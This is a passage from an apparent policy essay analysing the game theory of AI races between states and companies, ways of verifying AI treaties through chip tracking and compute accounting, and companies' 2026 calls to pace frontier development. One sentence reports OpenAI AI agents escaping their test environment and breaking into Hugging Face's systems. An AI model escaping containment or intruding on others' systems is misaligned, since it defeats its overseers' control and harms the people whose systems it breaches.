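Unequal odds don't change the threshold, because T and R are payoffs for cases in which the rival isn't building. But unequal odds can produce a deadlock. If one side has an 80% chance of winning when both build, it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint whenever the risk is below about 6%. A milder defeat can have the same effect, as in the last column of the table. Promises to share the winner's gains make losing less frightening, so they can weaken the case for not building.

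The definition of restraint matters more than any of these assumptions. In the essay's model, restraint means that nobody builds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, assume that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most mental work. They choose only whether to hurry. The first to finish gets A, the other gets B, and hurrying imposes a cost c on both. A careful country's chance of beating a hurried one is x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

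(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, hurrying is worth 24 to a country whose rival is careful, so a shared loss of 30 is enough to make careful development stable. If coming second were worth −100 instead of 20, hurrying would be worth 60, and a shared loss of 30 would not be enough. Fear of losing adds to the temptation here because a careful country still has a 50% chance of coming second.

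*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that someone eventually wins, even if both sides pause to make their AI safe. In its model, racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas make the game a stag hunt if a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both states race below that range and pause above it.

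A gap between the two states changes this. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if neither cuts corners, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses whatever the other side does, but the laggard races, because rushing is its only real chance of winning. The laggard would join the pause only if a catastrophe were more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deploying risky technologies, is less worrying when the rivals are only moderately hostile, because the laggard then does not use the technology unless it catches up.

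### Leaders who expect to win

Many people who favour racing think the danger is small or that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", so any arms control agreement would be unstable. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Ferguson doubts that the United States or China will accept limits on the most advanced AI while other states and companies pursue it. He also says that software is easy to hide and that inspections would invite espionage. Ferguson invests in AI companies, and two of Roussel's co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, but these interests don't show which side is right.

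Another critic, Hunter Ash, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. He writes that making AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that held back could not retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The essay replies that this conclusion holds only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

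The reply is correct about the threshold, but Ash's fear still matters. In the 20% example, suppose the harm from losing to the rival is 80 instead of 10. The game remains a stag hunt, but each side has to be 78% sure that the other will show restraint, up from 44%. Fear of being exploited can therefore start a race that neither side wants, as Jervis argued about the security dilemma.

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe below the threshold is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, even if the estimate is wrong. One such leader can be enough to start a race. Suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B at 2%, with the original payoffs. B expects to gain 8 by building alone, so it builds. A knows this and builds too, because it expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it doesn't. Better information about B's plans makes A more certain that it should race.

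Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly recognise the danger, citing polls, open letters and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. These are signs of concern, but a government gives up little by signing a statement. It is even harder to tell from this evidence how a government weighs a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

New evidence about the risk could change the game without any treaty. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round of the race is a deadlock in which two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two players who stay safe do better over the whole race, although each still gains by playing unsafe in any one round. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial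 General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that growing existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Races between companies

Companies weigh different gains and losses than states do. A company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth 100 and winning the race would add 300, its shareholders can expect to gain by racing unless the chance of a disaster that ruins the company exceeds 75%, however much the disaster would harm everyone else. This is the judgment-proof problem again. Managers who fear for their own lives, though, may be more cautious than their shareholders.

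In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and any AI that gets ahead of it may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each company can race, or it can pace itself by staying level with safety research. If the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain pacing. At medium risk, both racing and pacing are stable. At high risk, perpetual racing is no longer stable.

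As an invented example, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's profits by 82% and cuts its rival's by 26%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast and that each company values a dollar next year at 61 cents today. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant yearly risk, the middle range for that risk runs from about 14% to 26%. Within that range, pacing is possible because each company expects that if it breaks away, the other will race.

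Hidden work weakens that threat. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. With the same numbers and an 18% yearly risk, pacing is still sustainable if the delay is at most 13 months. If the yearly risk is just under 15%, the limit falls to about ten weeks.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. But such statements don't show whether a company would slow down if its rivals did, because even a company in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing.

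The American and Chinese governments could be in a stag hunt while the companies in each country are in a prisoner's dilemma. A pause agreed between the governments would then fail unless each government could restrain its own companies.

### Matching the remedy to the game

In a stag hunt, each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will too. In the 20% example, inspections that made each side more than 44% confident of this would be enough, without any threat of penalties.

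At a 5% risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so assurance that the other side will hold back is not enough. Racing while the other side holds back is worth 5 more than restraint, so the penalty for cheating has to be greater than 5. Early detection can serve as the penalty if the other side can still catch up. Under the arms control formula, inspectors would have to catch at least 53% of violations in time, or 82% if leaders put the risk at 2%. Repeated dealings can also supply a penalty, but only before the decisive breakthrough. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI may arrive only once and end the game, which would leave no later round to punish a cheat.

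In a deadlock, a state that prefers the race won't sign a treaty that penalises racing, so inspectors have no agreement to check. The payoffs, or leaders' beliefs about them, would have to change first, for example through an accident that made leaders raise their estimate of the risk. A government can, however, impose limits on companies even if they would all rather race.

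## Verification and treaties for AI between states

Inspectors can count missiles and weigh plutonium, but a trained AI model is a large file of numbers that someone can copy and store anywhere. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore concentrate on the hardware used to train models. Developing the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

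### What corresponds to plutonium

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium, because inspectors need to know what its owner does with it as well as where it is. A centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the same AI chips can answer customers' questions or train a more dangerous model.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a significant quantity of plutonium is an amount of computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their limit is somewhat below the amount of computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used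 to train its V3 model. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

A secret project with more hidden chips could cross this limit sooner. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and estimates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The other times in the table follow from that estimate.

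| Hidden chips | Time to cross the limit | How hard the site is to find, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Too small to require declaration |
| 100 | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |

Crossing the limit would not in itself produce a superintelligence. A run 100 times larger would occupy 10,000 chips for about four months, which is closer to the time inspectors would have for a response.

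The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, considers arms control for AI a category error. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability and the competition as one between industrial bases (chips, factories, talent and energy), which arms control was never designed to limit. The objection has some force, because a cap on battleships cost the civilian economy very little, while a cap on computing could cost it a great deal. But it concerns the cost of an agreement more than whether compliance could be verified, since chips and the factories that make them are among the easier things to count.

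### Counting chips and checking their work

Verification requires inspectors to confirm that declared chips do only what their owners claim and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that verification start with locating the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Future chips might instead report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

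One proposed way to verify an AI treaty is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and several small sites are harder to spot than one large one. Chip factories are much easier to watch. According to the MIRI draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

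The next method is bookkeeping similar to nuclear material accounting. A data centre records what its chips did in every hour, inspectors check a sample of the records, and the operator shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden run. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000 of them, or 4%. If inspectors can account for 97% of the hours, the operator could not have carried out the run there that month. But in a centre with 100,000 chips, the same run would take only 0.4% of the hours, so inspectors would have to account for almost all of them, a problem the IAEA also has with large plutonium plants.

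Inspectors could check the records by repeating a few of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code or data, and nobody has built one. A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering questions. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow link would carry text answers but not the traffic of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

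Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise such methods into six layers:

1. Security features inside the chips record what they have done.
2. Devices on the network cables intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, which inspectors compare with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
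5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Each government's intelligence services look for violations on their own.

Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so having several would provide backup if one failed. If each layer caught only 30% of violations and they worked independently, two would catch 51% and all six would catch 88%. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real gain from adding layers is probably smaller.

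The last three layers need no new technology, so they could start soon. The first three would show what a chip was doing, but Baker and colleagues expect them to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the methods they describe need years of development, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

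### Better algorithms, hidden sites and permitted work

Even a perfect count of chips would become a worse guide to AI ability as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit three years after the treaty was signed would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at signing. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

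The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Supporters of the ban note that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so governments could keep in touch with many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm, and an inspector can't easily tell from an interview what a mathematician is thinking about. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking compliance with the ban would be complex and sensitive.

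Undeclared chips are a second gap. Governments can search for them using sales records, electricity bills and satellite images, but millions of chips were already in use before anyone proposed to register them. A state that wanted a reserve could also hide some during the months allowed for declaring them.

The line between permitted and forbidden work may be the hardest part of a treaty to enforce. The MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, on the grounds that in August 2025 they did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. If models can do such research, inspectors have to know what the models are working on as well as whether the chips are being used for training. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without further training. He therefore treats training computation as a useful near-term warning sign, not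 as a measure of what an AI can do.

### Gan's agreement clock

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two governments would find a verified pause worth keeping. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly break the pause.

Gan derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks away. A catastrophe destroys everything. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. In the letters used here, the payoffs are:

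- **T**, a secret advance that succeeds: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- **R**, mutual pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- **P**, open race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- **S**, pausing while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. The lowest chance of detection that deters cheating is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. At that chance, cheating yields 1.0 about a third of the time and 3.2 otherwise, an average of 2.5, which is the same as restraint. The threshold is low because a country that cheats successfully gains only 0.7 over restraint, while one that is caught loses 1.5. A 32% chance of detection would give little protection if a government cheated anyway, since it would succeed about 68% of the time.

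Cheating has to be discovered before the follower catches up, and the time available depends on chips. During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause but less than six if it starts two years in, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

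The monitors then have less time to achieve the same 32%. Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at random, at a rate that depends on how much the countries spend. At the start, the countries need monitoring that exposes a violation after 31 months on average. Two years later, they need an average of 15 months, which costs about twice as much.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
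|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so the countries stop finding the pause worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never start the pause. If it costs half as much, cooperation remains possible for at least 31.8 months. The example stops there because the pause is due to end after 36 months, which leaves a cheat too little time to catch up before the other side restarts on schedule.

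Gan did not measure any of these values. The six-month lag and the initial catch-up time of 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control. The monitors in the model never raise a false alarm. The leader's chance to cheat also does not grow over time, and when Gan lets it grow with computing power, the limit can fall to 12.4 months. The model treats each review date separately, so it leaves out the possibility that two governments will foresee the end of a pause and start cheating before then.

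A more basic assumption is that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 only if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to disable its rival's programme.

Monitoring can fail to deter cheating if a race is too dangerous. The scenario behind the model puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at about 80%, twice the figure used for the payoffs. At that level, the leader would rather stay paused than join a race it expects to end in disaster, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

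A pause between closely matched rivals looks fairest but is also the hardest to protect, because they have even less time. If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

The direction of these results seems more reliable than the dates. A treaty that froze AI research but let the stock of chips grow would become easier to break each year. Governments could slow this by capping chip production, which the MIRI draft allows. In Gan's example, they could also agree to match each other's safety research and verify that they had done so. This would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and extend it to 25.5 months.

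### When better monitoring reveals more

Gan's monitoring costs include money and staff but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If each country fears losing secrets worth as much as it spends on monitoring, the total cost doubles, which in Gan's example rules out an agreement from the start. This transparency-security trade-off is hard to manage in a data centre, because one building may hold commercial products, intelligence work and a laboratory's most valuable research.

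Better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues, and Daley applies this to AI. A log that shows only a laboratory's daily computation could reveal how often it runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, the log might show when the next model is due. A government that hands over logs today also has to consider what a rival's future AI could extract from them.

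He describes a loop that can make an agreement harder as the technology improves:

1. A government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves its rival uncertain whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the original fear.

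Technology can't fix the third step. During the test ban talks, opponents of a treaty stressed that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical the method was, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Similarly, opponents of an AI treaty will always be able to describe another way to hide a training run.

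Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that they can confirm compliance without revealing anything else and that the inspected country can check what they recorded. The scanner at the gate of the Soviet missile plant was a simple example. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers the idea unproven against a determined state. He also recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades on such tests for the nuclear test ban, which he thinks would be too slow for AI.

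His argument is a warning, and it does not show that states can never escape the loop. The Soviet Union and the United States escaped a similar one with the 1987 INF Treaty. But their inspectors were checking missiles that both countries had agreed to destroy, while inspectors under an AI agreement would be in buildings that both sides wanted to keep using.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The MIRI draft is the most detailed public attempt to turn these ideas into treaty language. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, each with a veto. Within 120 days, members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. They would give the coalition's technical body a list of the chips, with serial numbers, and two weeks' notice before moving any.

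Training runs of up to 10²² operations would need no permission, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. For runs between those limits, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, and many were free to download, so governments could no longer recall them.

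The MIRI draft treaty borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them much easier to block. The convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, while the draft lets a single council member do it. The council would begin with two members, China and the United States, so each could block inspections on its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion, and both countries would continue their own intelligence work, but the rule would still let the strongest members avoid inspection where the treaty most needs to bind them.

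The penalties start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities that were developing superintelligence, even in countries that had not joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be difficult to enforce, as North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. The threat of force might be believable against a small country, but using force against China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power.

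Other possible ways to make leaving a treaty less attractive include switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, or locks that stop a chip from working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. These would act much faster than sanctions. But a switch that can enforce a treaty can also be used as a weapon, and Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any use of such a device.

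### Chips as the price of staying out

The Montreal Protocol kept outsiders from buying and selling ozone-destroying chemicals. The MIRI draft would similarly deny AI chips and the machines that make them to any country that didn't join. Members could still have both, under inspection.

Suppose a country values foreign chips at 5 and the freedom to develop AI without limits at 2. If it joins the treaty, it gets the chips, worth 5. If it stays out and has no chips of its own, it gets almost nothing, because the freedom is of little use without chips. If it can make chips that are 70% as good, staying out is worth 3.5 plus 2, or 5.5, so it will not join. In this example, the threat of losing access to foreign chips works until the country's own chips reach 60% of the value of foreign ones.

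Most countries are far below that level, so access to chips could be a strong reason for them to join. This would resemble the 1988 bank capital rules more than the ozone treaty, because a few suppliers control access and need not wait for many others to join. But the suppliers would have to cooperate, and the most important factories are in Taiwan, whose political status complicates any treaty with China. The draft suggests following the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country outside the treaty could also rent chips in a member country over the internet, though inspectors would be monitoring those chips.

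China is the most important exception. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the United States tightened its restrictions again and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

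A penalty for staying out of a treaty gives a state a reason to join only if joining removes the penalty. The United States already withholds its best chips from China to stay ahead, and it has not offered to supply them if China accepts limits. As long as China expects the restrictions to continue whether or not it signs, they give it a reason to develop its own industry but no reason to sign. Iraq faced similar incentives in the 1990s, when it had reason to think that full cooperation with inspectors would not end sanctions. Offering China chips under inspection would give it a reason to sign, but the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether the agreement would last.

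### What governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The dialogue's next session was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

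Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid fresh friction over chip restrictions (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

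On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, which help governments explain themselves and avoid misunderstandings. Unlike arms control in the usual sense, they don't limit what states may build or do. Both countries can still train whatever models they like and buy or make as many chips as they can. The Shenzhen understanding sets a rule for conduct, but Bessent described no way to check it. Inspectors would struggle to tell a commander who weighed a machine's advice from one who approved it after two seconds. The Manchester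 Compact is only a proposal for now, but it could become more than a confidence-building measure if governments accepted binding limits and let outsiders check them.

A telephone line does not change T, so it does little in a prisoner's dilemma. It helps more in a stag hunt, where it can ease each side's doubts about the other, and it may keep an accident from looking like an attack. For example, if an American AI system damaged a Chinese power grid by mistake, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement provided a channel for complaints and also set rules about what captains could do, so each navy knew what counted as a violation. Washington and Beijing have so far announced a channel but no comparable rules.

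Scher and colleagues propose starting with hotlines and declarations and adding limits later. Before any limits, the two governments would exchange confidential reports each year on their most powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs. Daley's example of a modest agreement also relies on advance notice, but adds monitoring to back it up. Both countries could still race after giving notice, but inspectors could check their declarations, and a government could cite a false one as a violation.

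## Repeated dealings and liability among AI companies

Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so each can see what the others have done and respond. A company that rushes out a poorly tested model in spring can expect its rivals to cut corners in summer. Suppose a company gets 5 if it alone cuts corners, 3 if every company shows restraint and 1 if they all cut corners. Restraint is then the better choice if the next release counts at least half as much as this one, and a company that expects to be in business for years should easily meet that condition.

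Cooperation is harder to sustain if one release could decide the race. If a decisive lead is worth 21 instead of 5, the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and even a fairly patient company, with a discount factor of 0.86, races.

AI that does AI research makes such a lead easier to imagine. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company with the best unreleased model may be the only one to know that the last round has come.

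### Safety promises since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set in advance the level of risk they would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their policies by February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By spring 2025 about a dozen of the 20 had published a policy, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

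Some companies kept their promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Elon Musk's xAI, however, missed its own deadline for a final policy by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul promise, which Google denied.

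Several companies also made their promises depend on their rivals. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training models when its safeguards were not ready. It said it would consider delaying if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

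Conditional promises resemble tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation. But most of them only allow a company to be less careful when a rival is careless, and don't oblige it to do more when a rival takes extra care.

A company can revise its policy for good reasons, without defecting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that fixed lists of requirements become outdated, and that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of a company's compliance work. But outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a self-serving one, much as the railways could not tell a rival's secret discount from a week of weak demand. The company faces no penalty in either case.

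### The calls for pacing

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who was in front. The following week, OpenAI published a post calling for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* attributes the post to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

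In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text and counts 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Pachocki of OpenAI, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

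That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It didn't wait for its rivals, so a company will sometimes pause alone, at least after its own accident.

In September the proposals became more specific. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, in a passage that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then set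 out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, though he did not propose halting training. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone in the race, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

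Embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detecting a company that raced in secret. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

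The evaluators' reports alone would be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and evaluators can't fine the company that invited them. By November, Anthropic's evaluators had started work, and Amodei was asking for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally.

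### When a pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reason for them, including agreements to limit output. A pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors not to develop or sell certain products. Companies that lose such a case pay three times the damages.

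The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. The table compares several ways of arranging this, using Felstead's legal judgements.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
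|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High | A court may condemn it outright |
| A law orders the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

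Commitment, notice, verification and punishment make a pause more likely to hold. A plaintiff would also need evidence of them to prove that the companies had an agreement. The railway cartel depended on the same features, including verification through weekly figures on each member's traffic. If a pause were an illegal cartel, leniency rules might reward the first company to confess.

Companies run less legal risk if they only watch one another and make no agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described rivals matching each other's prices without an agreement as "not in itself unlawful". By the same reasoning, a company could slow down, see whether others followed, and speed up if they didn't. Soldiers on the Western Front, who could see the opposing trench, kept their truces this way. An AI company can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it would find it harder to tell whether they had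 slowed down.

Public statements make the boundary less clear. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

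AI companies that agree to a pause might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and the Court would not let an industry argue that it was an exception. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But even if a company might win, its lawyers have to consider the years of litigation.

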